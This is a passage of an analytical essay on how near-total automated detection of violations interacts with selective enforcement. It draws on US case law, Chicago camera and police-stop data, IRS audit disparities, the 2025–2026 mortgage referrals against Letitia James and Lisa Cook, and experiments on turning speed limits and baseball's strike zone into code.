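Selective enforcement by race has been unconstitutional in the United States since *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). A San Francisco ordinance required anyone who ran a laundry in a wooden building to get permission from the city's board of supervisors. The board refused about 200 Chinese owners but allowed about 80 non-Chinese owners to keep operating under similar conditions. The Supreme Court held that a law that is fair on its face still denies equal protection if officials apply it with "an evil eye and an unequal hand".

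Yick Wo could prove his case by comparing the people the board refused with the people it allowed to stay open. A driver with a speeding ticket can't make that comparison, because nobody knows who else was speeding.

*United States v. Armstrong* (1996) made that gap very hard to overcome. Black defendants facing federal crack cocaine charges in Los Angeles suspected that prosecutors had singled them out by race, and asked to see the prosecutors' records. They offered evidence that the defendant was Black in all 24 similar cases that the local federal defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court said this was not enough. The defendants first needed some evidence that the government could have prosecuted similar people of other races and had chosen not to. Much of that evidence would be in the records they were asking for, and it would not exist if the police had never noticed the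 other offenders.

In the same year, the Supreme Court ruled out another kind of challenge in *Whren v. United States*. Plainclothes vice officers in a "high drug area" of Washington, D.C., stopped two Black men for turning without signaling and driving off too fast, and found drugs. Their department's policy barred plainclothes officers from making ordinary traffic stops. The Court held that the stop was reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, because the traffic violation justified it regardless of the officers' real motive. It told people who suspect racial discrimination to bring an equal protection claim instead, where they face the obstacles set by *Armstrong*. *Arbitrary Law Enforcement is Unreasonable* (Witmer-Rich, 2016) argues that *Whren* leaves the police unaccountable for how they choose to enforce traffic law.

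Near-total detection would supply the comparison that *Armstrong* requires. If cameras recorded all 100,000 violations in the invented town, a lawyer could compare the 400 drivers who got tickets with the 99,600 who did not, much as Holz and his co-authors did with the Lyft data. She would still have to persuade a judge to give her access to the records. She would also have to prove that officials meant to discriminate, because an unequal result alone is not enough under American constitutional law.

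### Taking the officer out

In *Discretionless Policing* (2007), Elizabeth Joh, an American law professor, proposed avoiding the courts altogether. She explains that police often use traffic stops to look for drugs and guns in the cars of people they already suspect, and that the vehicle code is so detailed that they can find a reason to stop almost anyone. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had described how police learn to recognize "symbolic assailants", people whose appearance they associate with crime. Joh argues that on American roads these are minority drivers.

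At the time, the federal government was planning to equip cars with short-range radios that would report their speed, location and mechanical faults to receivers along the road. Joh listed the seven reasons police most often gave for stopping a car and judged that the system could handle six of them, from speeding to drunk driving. She was unsure only about seat belts. Under such a system, the two men in *Whren* would have received a ticket in the mail, and the police would have needed evidence of a drug crime to stop them.

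Skolnick doubted that anyone could eliminate discretion, because even a parking officer can let someone off once "a person enters the scene". Joh answers that under automated enforcement this doesn't happen until the driver appeals, and an appeal leaves a written record that a roadside conversation usually does not. The criminologist Ronald Clarke suggested that people want a "sporting chance" of getting away with everyday offenses. Joh accepts that many do, but does not think they are entitled to one. She takes more seriously the worry that people will feel alienated from a law that no human applies to them.

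In *Race, Technology, and the Future of Policing* (2016), Bennett Capers, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, proposes cameras in virtually all public spaces, face recognition that draws on driver's licence and social media photos, police access to commercial data, and scanners that detect a concealed gun from a distance. A scanner could show an officer that the bulge in a Black teenager's jacket is a phone and that the white tourist beside him has a gun.

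Capers, who is Black, knows that this sounds like Big Brother, but he answers that privacy is already unequal. In the longer *Race, Policing, and Technology* (2017), he describes the trade as less "hard surveillance" (stops and searches) of people of color in return for more "soft surveillance" of everyone. He calls this redistributing privacy, and asks white readers which kind of policing they would choose if they did not know their race.

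His figures make the existing system hard to defend. New York police recorded 4.4 million stops between 2004 and 2012, and more than 83 per cent of the people stopped were Black or Latino. Officers found about one gun per thousand stops. In New Jersey, state troopers found evidence of crime in 13 per cent of their searches of Black motorists and 25 per cent of their searches of white ones. The two rates would probably be closer if troopers had required the same level of suspicion for both groups, though the rates could differ for other reasons.

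Capers's proposal depends heavily on what the databases contain. He wants officers to use them to check whether a suspect has a history of violence or of resisting arrest, but many of the entries come from the policing he criticizes. A man the police have stopped twenty times has had twenty chances to acquire a record, so an officer who consults the database may treat him as more dangerous than a neighbor who behaves the same way. Joh's proposal avoids this problem because a speed sensor does not need to identify the driver until it issues the ticket.

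Both authors hope for equality, but a system can treat people equally at one stage and unequally at another. Detection is equal if two people who commit the same violation are equally likely to be noticed. Charging is equal if the authorities are equally likely to penalize both. The burden is equal if the penalty is about equally hard on both.

### Cameras and patrols in Chicago

Chicago has both speed cameras and many police stops, so camera and police enforcement can be compared directly there. *The Racial Composition Of Road Users, Traffic Citations, And Police Stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) used phone location data on about 46 million trips to estimate the racial mix of drivers on each road, then compared it with the racial mix of people ticketed by cameras and of people stopped by police.

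On roads where half of the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54 per cent of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70 per cent of the police stops. They were therefore about 1.2 times as likely as other drivers to get a camera ticket and about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police. On roads where half of the drivers were white, white drivers received about half of the camera tickets but accounted for less than 20 per cent of the stops.

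The comparison is imperfect. Officers record the race of the people they stop, but the researchers inferred a ticketed driver's race from the census tract where the city mailed the ticket, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. They also do not know why Black drivers got slightly more camera tickets than expected. The cameras deal with speeding, whereas more than half of the police stops in 2023 were for license plates, registration or equipment. These differences could explain part of the gap, but probably not a drop in the white share from half to under a fifth. The Florida study, which compares drivers at the same speed, supports the same conclusion.

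Chicago also shows that Joh was right to warn that automation would curb discretion only if it replaced police stops. Stops there rose from fewer than 200,000 in 2016 to more than 570,000 in 2023, according to *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024). David Levinson, who co-wrote the study, wants the city to automate enforcement of plate and registration rules too, which would remove the most common reason for a stop. But unless the police also give up those stops, as Joh proposed, drivers could face both the cameras and the patrols.

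Camera placement also matters. ProPublica's *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* reports that city officials had known since at least April 2020 that the cameras sent the most tickets to predominantly Black ZIP codes. This is compatible with what Xu and colleagues found. Suppose a town has two roads with the same traffic and the same amount of speeding, but 80 per cent of the drivers on the first are Black, compared with 20 per cent on the second. If the only camera is on the first road and tickets drivers in exact proportion to that road's racial makeup, 80 per cent of the town's tickets go to Black drivers, who make up half of all its drivers. Adding a camera on the second road lowers their share of tickets to 50 per cent.

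Uneven placement is therefore an objection to partial camera coverage, and it weakens as coverage spreads. Capers notes that American surveillance cameras cluster in poor, Black and brown areas and around possible terrorist targets, and wants to extend them everywhere for that reason. But a city that first installs cameras on the east side may never extend them to the west side if west-side residents have more influence over the council. Joh's proposal to put equipment in every car would avoid this problem. For speeding, the evidence supports the claim that full coverage would make detection more equal, and automatic tickets would extend that equality to charging.

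### Perfect knowledge and the tax authority

Speeding is much the same offense whoever commits it, but people underpay their taxes in different ways. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, yet *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The study covered about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014, and estimated race from names and neighborhoods. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and moderate-income workers paid through the tax system. The IRS selects most audits of these claimants by computer.

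To find out why, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, in which examiners check a return almost line by line. Using the results for people who claimed the credit, they simulated an agency that knows what is wrong with every return but can audit only 1.45 per cent of them, the actual rate for this group. They then varied what the agency was trying to find.

| How the agency chooses whom to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
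|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, known perfectly | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest underpayments of any kind, known perfectly | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest underpayments of any kind, predicted by a model | 0.45% | 1.71% |

According to public documents, the main IRS program for these audits looks for wrongly claimed credits. If the IRS knew exactly which credits were wrongly claimed, the gap would fall from about 2 percentage points to 1.1, so better detection alone might remove nearly half of it. One likely cause of the excess is missing data. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs on a return, and the father's details are missing more often for children whom Black taxpayers claim. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the inspector general who oversees the IRS (TIGTA),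 describes how the agency has filled in much of the missing information, mostly for mothers. Information on fathers is still missing more often for Black and Hispanic families.

Both the second and third rows are based on the same perfect knowledge, but the racial gap reverses. Black claimants more often make mistakes about which children they may claim, while the people who hide the most business income are disproportionately not Black. An agency that knew about every violation but could not pursue them all could therefore produce either disparity, depending on which kind of violation it chose to pursue.

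Perfect enforcement would remove that choice, but not all of the difference. Examiners found a wrongly claimed child on an estimated 26.6 per cent of Black claimants' returns and 16.3 per cent of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure is part of the reason. Someone who lives with an unmarried partner and helps to support the partner's child may not be allowed to claim that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married. A perfect detector would apply this rule identically to everyone and still catch Black families more often, because the rule, which only Congress can change, fits their circumstances less well.

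Cost also helps explain whom the IRS audits. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with about $23 for any other claimant. Targeting the largest underpayments instead would raise the share of business returns among these audits from 3 to 93 per cent and multiply the cost nearly tenfold, although the additional tax found would more than cover it.

The IRS has started to respond by cutting the number of these audits and introducing a new scoring model. In August 2024, it also began testing a machine learning model that selects returns for mail audits of business expenses. But TIGTA found in May 2025 that the agency had not set any measurable goal for reducing the racial gap.

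### Whose violations leave records

Automated detection tends to begin where good records already exist. Software can compare a claimed child with a birth certificate in a moment, but no official document shows what a builder earned in cash. Elzayn and colleagues note that even line-by-line audits miss underreporting, mostly at the top of the income distribution. This matters little for their own study of low-income workers, but it means that detection could be nearly total for a cleaner and far from total for a wealthy investor. Thomas similarly argued that privileged offenders are harder to catch.

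The same thing can happen within a single workplace. A supermarket's cameras record a cashier who takes 20 dollars from the till, but not a manager who leaves two hours off the cashier's payslip. AI could find the missing hours by comparing payroll files with her login and logout times, if the state required the company to hand over both. How equally different offenses are detected therefore depends largely on whose records the state demands. The traffic studies do not test this, because they compare people who commit the same offense on the same roads.

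### What the penalty costs

A fine of 200 dollars is half a week's pay for someone who earns 400 dollars a week and a twentieth for someone who earns 4,000. The difference can grow, as it did in Ferguson, where people who missed a court date or could not pay faced arrest warrants and, until shortly before the investigation ended, larger fines. The investigators found that minor offenses could lead to "crippling debts", jail, and the loss of a license, a job or a home. An unbiased camera issuing the same tickets would have left these consequences in place.

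Tax audits burden people before anyone has proved a violation. The IRS usually freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, and it generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer does not answer its letter in time. Elzayn and colleagues note that Black taxpayers fail to respond more often, and that failing to respond does not show that someone was ineligible. With more detection, the IRS would send more of these letters.

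On the other hand, an automated ticket spares the driver an encounter with an armed officer. In Sacramento, Black drivers had the lowest rate of citations even though police stopped and searched them more than any other group, the ACLU of Northern California reported in May 2026. Officers seized nothing in 90 per cent of searches during traffic stops. If cameras replaced those stops, Black drivers might pay more in fines but be searched far less often. Many would probably accept that exchange, though those least able to pay the fines would have the most reason to refuse it.

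The effect on equality depends largely on whether legislators lower fines as detection improves. The driver in the invented town commits eleven violations a day, or about 27,500 over ten years of commuting, and gets one ticket. If that ticket is 200 dollars, a fine of less than one cent per violation would take the same total from her. A poor driver would find small, predictable charges easier to manage than a rare large bill. But if the council keeps the fine at 200 dollars, her first day under the new cameras will cost her 2,200 dollars. Finland bases its fines for serious speeding on the driver's income, which makes the burden more equal between rich and poor drivers. An automated system could do the same if lawmakers gave it access to income records.

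## What if officials detect everything but still choose whom to charge?

Cameras make charging equal only if every recorded violation leads to a ticket. This is rarely possible for offenses more serious than speeding, because each charge needs a prosecutor, usually a defense lawyer, and sometimes a judge and jury. AI can find violations much faster than a state can train and pay lawyers and judges, so officials would know of far more violations than they could pursue and would have to choose among them.

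### The arithmetic of choice

In a hypothetical country of ten million adults, half commit one crime each in a given year, usually a minor one. Prosecutors can bring 50,000 cases a year. If the police notice 100,000 of the five million crimes, prosecutors must leave half of the people they could charge uncharged. If software detects all five million and nobody hires more prosecutors, that share rises to 99 per cent.

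The average offender's risk of a charge is 1 per cent either way. But officials used to be unaware of 98 per cent of offenders, whereas now, as in the invented town, they know about them all and choose whom to charge.

Suppose a minister in this country has 1,000 outspoken critics, who break the law as often as everyone else. Under partial detection, the police notice crimes by about ten of them, so even a prosecutor who does whatever the minister wants can charge only those ten. Under full detection, the prosecutor can charge 500. This uses 1 per cent of her office's capacity, and the total number of charges stays at 50,000 a year, so the published statistics look normal. If each critic had an independent one-in-two chance of offending each year, about 969 would commit at least one crime within five years. The real figure would be lower, since some people offend repeatedly and others hardly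 ever.

The example assumes that the police notice crimes at random, but they have always been able to investigate someone they dislike. That takes detectives weeks of work, and their colleagues may object or talk to a journalist. Looking up a name in a complete record of violations takes seconds, and one person can do it alone. Full detection therefore makes more difference to the hundreds of minor critics who were never worth investigating than to the few famous ones, whom a determined government would have investigated anyway.

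AI may also help prosecutors work faster, but even if they could bring ten times as many cases, they would still pass over 90 per cent of the offenders they knew about. Officials can also use a file without bringing a case, and it may be enough to let someone know that the file exists.

### Choosing the person first

Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general and later a Supreme Court justice, described this danger to federal prosecutors in an April 1940 speech, *The Federal Prosecutor* (Jackson, 1940). He said that ten times the Justice Department's staff could not deal with every probable violation of federal law, and that a police force that strictly enforced the traffic laws would arrest half of all drivers on any given morning. Prosecutors therefore have to choose their cases, which also lets them choose defendants.

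Jackson thought the power to choose whom to charge was the most dangerous one a prosecutor had. There were so many crimes on the books that a prosecutor had a fair chance of finding a technical violation by almost anyone. He could therefore start by "picking the man and then searching the law books" for something to charge him with. Jackson warned that people would then really be prosecuted for being unpopular with those in power or for holding the wrong political views.

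Jackson noted that in 1940 a prosecutor who had chosen a target still had to put investigators to work finding an offense. Near-total detection would do most of that work in advance, for everyone. Jackson's safeguards were mainly personal. He relied on the prosecutor's sense of fair play and on Senate confirmation of the presidential appointees who ran federal prosecutors' offices.

William Stuntz, an American law professor, explained in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) why prosecutors have so many crimes to choose from. Legislators gain votes by creating new crimes and seldom lose any by making old ones too broad. Prosecutors like broad, overlapping crimes because they are easier to prove, and because a defendant who faces several charges for one act has a strong reason to plead guilty to one. Since budgets limit the number of prosecutions, a broader code mainly gives prosecutors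 more people and charges to choose from. Their choices then determine what the law is in practice more than the statutes do.

Darryl Brown, another law professor, has objected that legislatures repeal and narrow crimes more often than this account implies. But few people dispute that American codes are broad. A broader code makes more people offenders, and better detection gives the state evidence against more of them. If the invented country had a much shorter code, which only 5 per cent of adults broke each year, full detection would reveal 500,000 crimes and let the prosecutor charge 50 of the minister's critics instead of 500.

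### The mortgage referrals

American mortgage records offer a recent test. Borrowers often get a lower interest rate on a home they intend to live in than on a holiday home or a rental property, so they must state in the paperwork which it is. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-controlled companies, buy home loans from lenders and hold data on many millions of them. Bill Pulte, whom President Trump appointed to run the Federal Housing Finance Agency, regulates and chairs both companies.

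In May 2025 Fannie Mae announced a crime detection unit that would use software from Palantir, which made ICE's ELITE tool, to search its loan data for signs of fraud. Around the same time, Pulte began asking the Justice Department to prosecute well-known people over their mortgages. They included Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had won a civil fraud case against Trump; the California Democrats Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell; and Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. All four denied wrongdoing.

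No public evidence shows that the Palantir software produced any of these referrals. Pulte relied on media reports in his letter about James. Cook's lawyer says that neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac bought the loan at the center of her case. Anyone can read most American mortgage agreements in county land records. The referrals are better evidence of what an official can do with searchable records and a list of names than of what AI can find.

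The government alleges that in 2021, before she joined the Federal Reserve, Lisa Cook signed mortgage agreements that described both a house in Michigan and a flat in Atlanta as her main residence, and that she later advertised the flat for rent. The White House treats these acts together as grounds for firing her. Trump wrote in a memorandum that "it is my job to ensure the laws are faithfully executed", and that this includes firing subordinates who cannot be trusted to tell the truth (quoted in Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*).

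This argument has some force. Governors of the Federal Reserve help supervise banks, and a false statement to a bank can be a serious crime. Prosecutors have always had good reason to pursue prominent offenders, since more people hear about the case. Few people would want officials to be allowed to lie to their lenders just because others do it too.

Lowell (2026), in *Response by Governor Lisa D. Cook to August 5, 2026, Notice*, calls the Atlanta form an oversight. He is Cook's lawyer, but he cites documents. Cook began her search on the lender's website by asking about a loan for a vacation home, and other papers described the flat as her second home. The lender knew she had a full-time job in Michigan. Lowell says she never rented out the flat, and that nobody has shown she got a better rate.

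If that is right, the wrong conclusion was drawn from an accurate record. Two signed forms can show that a statement was false, but they do not alone prove the intent to deceive that fraud requires.

**How common the conduct is.** Lowell also cites press reports that Trump took out mortgages on two Florida homes in 1993, seven weeks apart, and pledged to live in each. He says reports describe similar pairs of loans for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Attorney General Todd Blanche. The White House responded that the same lender made both of Trump's loans and could hardly have been fooled. Some or all of these loans may be as innocent as Cook says hers was.

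The evidence about borrowers in general is better. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia reported in 2023 that about a third of the people in their data who bought homes as investments had claimed they would live in them. They found this in every main type of loan, and well after the housing bubble of the 2000s. Yet federal courts sentence only a few dozen people a year for mortgage fraud of any kind. Who is charged therefore depends far more on whom officials choose to investigate than on the rule itself.

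### How the courts responded

James is the only one of the four prosecutors are known to have charged over a mortgage. Goudsward (2026) reports in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases* that Trump named her in a September 2025 social media post demanding that his attorney general act against his adversaries. The federal prosecutor for eastern Virginia had just resigned under pressure to charge her and James Comey, the former FBI director, according to Bloomberg Government's *James Comey, Letitia James Charges Dismissed by US Judge*. The administration replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, one of Trump's former personal lawyers, who had never prosecuted a case.

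Within about two weeks, Halligan obtained an indictment for bank fraud and making false statements to a lender. Pulte's referral had focused on a house James helped a relative to buy in 2023. The indictment concerned a different house, bought in 2020, which James allegedly rented out after promising to use it as a second home. Prosecutors put her gain at about 19,000 dollars over the life of the loan. Together with the president's post and the change of prosecutor, the change of house comes close to the sequence Jackson described, though it proves little on its own because investigators often find one offense while looking into another.

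In November 2025 a judge dismissed the charges because the government had appointed Halligan unlawfully. Prosecutors then asked two other grand juries, panels of citizens who decide whether a case should proceed, to approve the charges again, and both refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justice Department Appeals Dismissal of James, Comey Indictments*. The government argues on appeal that the judge's ruling would wrongly limit the attorney general's power to fill vacancies. Two of the three judges hearing the appeal in September 2026 appeared to agree that the appointment invalidated the charges, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*.

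Prosecutors had not charged Cook with any crime by early November 2026, according to The Dispute Index's *White House committee on firing Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Her case is about whether the president could fire her. The law allows a president to fire a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", and the government argued that courts could not review Trump's judgment of what counted as cause. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 5–4 in June 2026. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the majority held that Cook was entitled to notice of the allegation against her and a chance to answer it. The majority said that cause would depend partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to her duties, but did not decide whether she had done anything wrong. Justice Thomas, in dissent,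 thought the allegation was cause enough.

Trump then set up a three-member committee to hold a closed hearing and recommend whether to fire Cook. One member, his chief economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already said that the president had cause, according to Lowell. In November Cook declined to attend. The committee has warned her that it "reserves the right to draw adverse inferences" from her absence, ABC News reports in *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

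So far the courts have protected both women, but neither ruling depended on why officials picked them. James argued that the prosecution was vindictive, but the judge dismissed the case on other grounds without ruling on that claim. Cook could rely on a statute that protects very few people. A nurse who had signed the same two forms would have no fixed term of office, and her employer might well fire her as soon as it heard about a referral.

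### Files as leverage

*Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Pulte examined Blanche's mortgages as well as those of Trump's opponents. Blanche was then the second most senior official at the Justice Department, and the two were clashing over the investigations. Some officials believed that Pulte wanted material to undermine Blanche and others and push them to move faster. Their accounts are anonymous and may be mistaken about his motives, and someone defending Pulte could see the scrutiny of Blanche as even-handed. If the officials are right, the files also put pressure on the people who decide whether to charge.

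The agency may soon have fewer people to investigate what its records reveal. Pulte is moving to cut the budget of its inspector general, the internal watchdog that investigates mortgage fraud, by more than 60 per cent. Kurtz (2026) reports in *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* that staff told Congress the cut would end essentially all of their criminal investigations. Kurtz regards the cut as retaliation, because the office had been involved in an earlier investigation of Pulte. Whatever the motive, with fewer investigators, a larger share of suspected frauds would go uninvestigated, and fewer people could question how the director picks names.

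In June 2026 Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence, a post he was leaving by October. A Techdirt opinion piece objected that he would oversee agencies with access to vast stores of intercepted communications, which the FBI could search for Americans' messages without a warrant. The appointment shows how quickly a government can give someone who has searched one set of records authority over a much larger one, though the piece offers no evidence that Pulte misused this access.

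### Evidence from authoritarian states

The best statistical evidence that governments use AI surveillance against political opposition comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared records of local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, and where they had bought more, weather that would normally bring protesters out led to less unrest than elsewhere. Because officials cannot control the weather, this result is more convincing than a simple comparison of places with and without cameras.

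The study does not show how the cameras reduced unrest. The police may have picked out organizers and charged them, or people may have stayed home because they expected the police to recognize them. A government that wants less unrest may not care which happened, but only the first is selective charging.

A Russian case shows the selection more clearly. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly assembled object". In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition and held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin had broken the notification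 rule, but it was trivial, and without the cameras the police might not have been able to find him.

Some governments also expand their capacity to punish. According to a Chinese official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, a data system in southern Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning detention camps, and placed 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged. The authorities detained this many people by skipping trials for nearly all of them and by concentrating on a region where most people belonged to a Muslim minority.

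These governments did not become authoritarian because they bought cameras, and they can jail opponents without evidence of any offense. Democracies have independent judges and, in the United States, grand juries, which restrained prosecutors in the James case. The evidence from these governments is therefore a poor guide to how often a democracy would misuse full detection, though it is more useful for judging what a government could do with the same equipment if those checks failed.

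### Could a state charge everyone?

If the problem is that officials choose whom to charge, one solution is to charge every offender. States can come close to this for simple offenses. France uses automated cameras to issue millions of speeding fines every year, and most people pay without a hearing.

This does not work for crimes that need a trial. Contested speeding tickets alone would strain the invented town's courts, and a criminal trial takes far longer than a traffic hearing. The invented country would need a hundred times as many trials even if the same share of defendants pleaded guilty, and that share would fall if defendants knew the courts could not try them all. As in Italy, officials would end up choosing which cases to take first.

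Even if officials had to charge everyone, they could still choose the charges. If one act breaks three laws, a prosecutor can offer a friend the mildest charge and threaten an enemy with all three. To remove this choice, the state would also have to fix the charge and the penalty, which it can do for speeding but not easily for fraud.

### Could it charge by fixed criteria?

A more practical proposal is to publish criteria and charge everyone who meets them. The country could charge only the most serious 1 per cent of crimes, or draw 50,000 cases by lot. A lottery would be especially hard to abuse. It would pick about five of the minister's 500 critics with a crime on file, so if prosecutors charged 50, anyone could see that something was wrong. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has defended random selection in policing partly because it treats people alike. A lottery could pass over a violent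 robbery and pick a forged parking permit, but the state could hold separate draws for serious and minor crimes, or charge all the serious ones.

The criteria must be fixed before anyone sees the names. Suppose officials investigate anyone who signed for two main residences within a year, going back ten years, which is generally how long federal prosecutors have to bring bank fraud charges. That rule covers Cook's loans from 2021 but not Trump's from 1993 or Bessent's from 2007. The ten-year limit is defensible, and Congress adopted it long before this dispute. But an official who already knew the dates could choose a different limit to get the result he wanted. The simulated tax audits showed that even neutral-sounding criteria can determine which group faces enforcement.

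Criteria also need someone to enforce them. The Justice Department's published principles forbid its prosecutors to consider a person's political beliefs when deciding whether to charge, but by their own terms they give defendants no rights that a court could enforce. They also come too late if another agency has already chosen whose records to search. A filtered dragnet, which reveals only people who match the details of a known crime, would at least prevent officials from starting a search with a particular person's name.

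A legislature could instead let an independent body choose whom to charge. In the United States, this would probably fail at the federal level. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents must generally be able to fire senior executive officials at will. It treated the Federal Reserve as an exception because of its history, but prosecution is much closer to the core of executive power than setting interest rates is. Independent selection would be easier in countries whose prosecutors are already independent of the government, such as Italy, although those countries still need a check on the prosecutors.

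Fixed criteria therefore look workable for offenses that a record can prove almost by itself, as long as outsiders can see which cases officials chose not to charge. They are much less reliable for offenses such as fraud, where someone must judge what a person intended and can favor a friend. Narrowing the law or recording fewer violations is safer for those offenses.

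## Can a machine tell what the law forbids?

A speed limit is about the easiest rule to automate. The law sets a maximum, a sensor measures the car's speed, and nobody has to work out what the driver intended. If someone has to interpret even a speed limit before software can apply it, laws against fraud or loitering will require far more interpretation.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

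Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested this in an experiment they presented in 2013. They recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the readings and a list of speed limits. They asked each programmer, working alone, to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, and they had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to implement "the letter of the law" and another its intent. A third worked from a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked, and the researchers talked them through it.

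Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programmers all had the same data, but their programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Some students, especially in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The specification reduced the differences but did not eliminate them.

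The counts diverged largely because a speed limit does not define how to count offenses within a stretch of speeding. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second. The driver in the invented town stays above 50 for 40 seconds, drops to 49 for two seconds, then goes above 50 for another 30, never exceeding 56. A program would issue 70 tickets if it counted readings, two if it counted unbroken stretches above 50, and one if it counted trips. If it copied the police and ignored anything under 58, it would issue none. At 200 dollars a ticket, she could owe anything from nothing to 14,000 dollars. Even the count of eleven violations on her ordinary trip to work depends on such a choice.

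Lawmakers rarely had to settle this, because an officer with a radar gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket. They also had little reason to consider hilly roads, where the car in the experiment exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to the limit. The researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all of them said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

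The students had no legal training, and a real traffic authority would test its software and consult lawyers, so real systems would probably differ less from one another. But someone would still have to choose between 70 tickets and two. If the legislature has not chosen, whoever writes the specification will decide, or a programmer will, and she may not realize that she is making law.

Some laws are much easier to turn into code. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a programming language that follows the French tax code clause by clause. This works because much of tax law is already arithmetic and taxpayers supply the numbers. The program can calculate what a deduction is worth, but someone still has to decide whether a dinner was a business expense.

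### Baseball's two strike zones

American professional baseball has worked on automating a single rule for longer than most governments have. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an invisible box above home plate. If it did, the pitch is a strike, which counts against the batter, and if not, it is a ball, which counts in his favor. The rulebook defines the box precisely, and cameras can track a pitch to within a fraction of an inch.

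Even so, Major League Baseball experimented for seven years, starting in 2019, before it used its automated system in regular-season games. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) studies that process. The system now enforces a different strike zone from the one in the rulebook.

| | Rulebook zone | Machine zone | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, in the batting stance | 53.5% of standing height | The system could not measure the stance reliably |
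| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batting stance | 27% of standing height | The same |
| Shape | A box over the whole plate | A flat plane at the middle of the plate | The box produced strikes that umpires did not call |

The league changed the zone's shape because of curveballs, which drop sharply as they cross the plate. A curveball that clips the front of the box is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call it a ball. When the league first programmed the machine to use the box as written, players found the zone strange. Umpires warned that if they called such pitches strikes, nobody would believe them. So the league made the zone flat and moved it back until the machine's calls mostly matched the umpires'.

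Entertainment also influenced the percentages. Fans wanted to see more balls in play, so the league tried setting the top of the strike zone at 51 and 56 per cent of the batter's height and watched how strikeouts and walks changed. Fans told the researchers that the finished system was extremely accurate, and one put it at 99 per cent, although the machine was not measuring the strike zone defined in the rulebook.

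Wang and colleagues conclude that "enforcement technology itself constitutes what the rule is", which slightly overstates the case for law, since a driver can ask a court to compare the camera's setting with the statute. But automation forces a choice between the written rule and the customary one, 50 or 58 in the invented town. Fuller's requirement of congruence allows either, as long as the town publishes the rule it enforces.

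The league also had to decide how often to use the machine. In its 2024 survey, 54 per cent of players and coaches wanted a challenge system, in which an umpire makes each call and a team can appeal to the machine until it has lost two challenges. Another 38 per cent preferred human umpires alone, and 8 per cent wanted the machine to call every pitch. Fans were more open to full automation, at 23 per cent, but 47 per cent preferred challenges. The league chose the challenge system, and in 2024 trials in the top minor league, teams challenged about four calls a game, roughly 1 per cent of pitches.

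Some of the reasons for this preference apply only to sport. Catchers practice moving their gloves so that a bad pitch looks like a strike, and many fans admire the skill, whereas few people admire a driver who fools a judge. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what people want from traffic law. But baseball's challenge system suggests a different design for enforcement, in which a human decides first and the people affected by the decision can demand a measurement. With a speed camera, the measurement comes first, and the accused driver must then find a human to hear her appeal.

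### When the rule is made of words

Most laws depend on words more than numbers. Lawyers often use the example of a park that bans vehicles. If an ambulance drives in to reach an injured child, has its driver broken the rule? An ambulance is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but the council probably banned vehicles to keep visitors safe.

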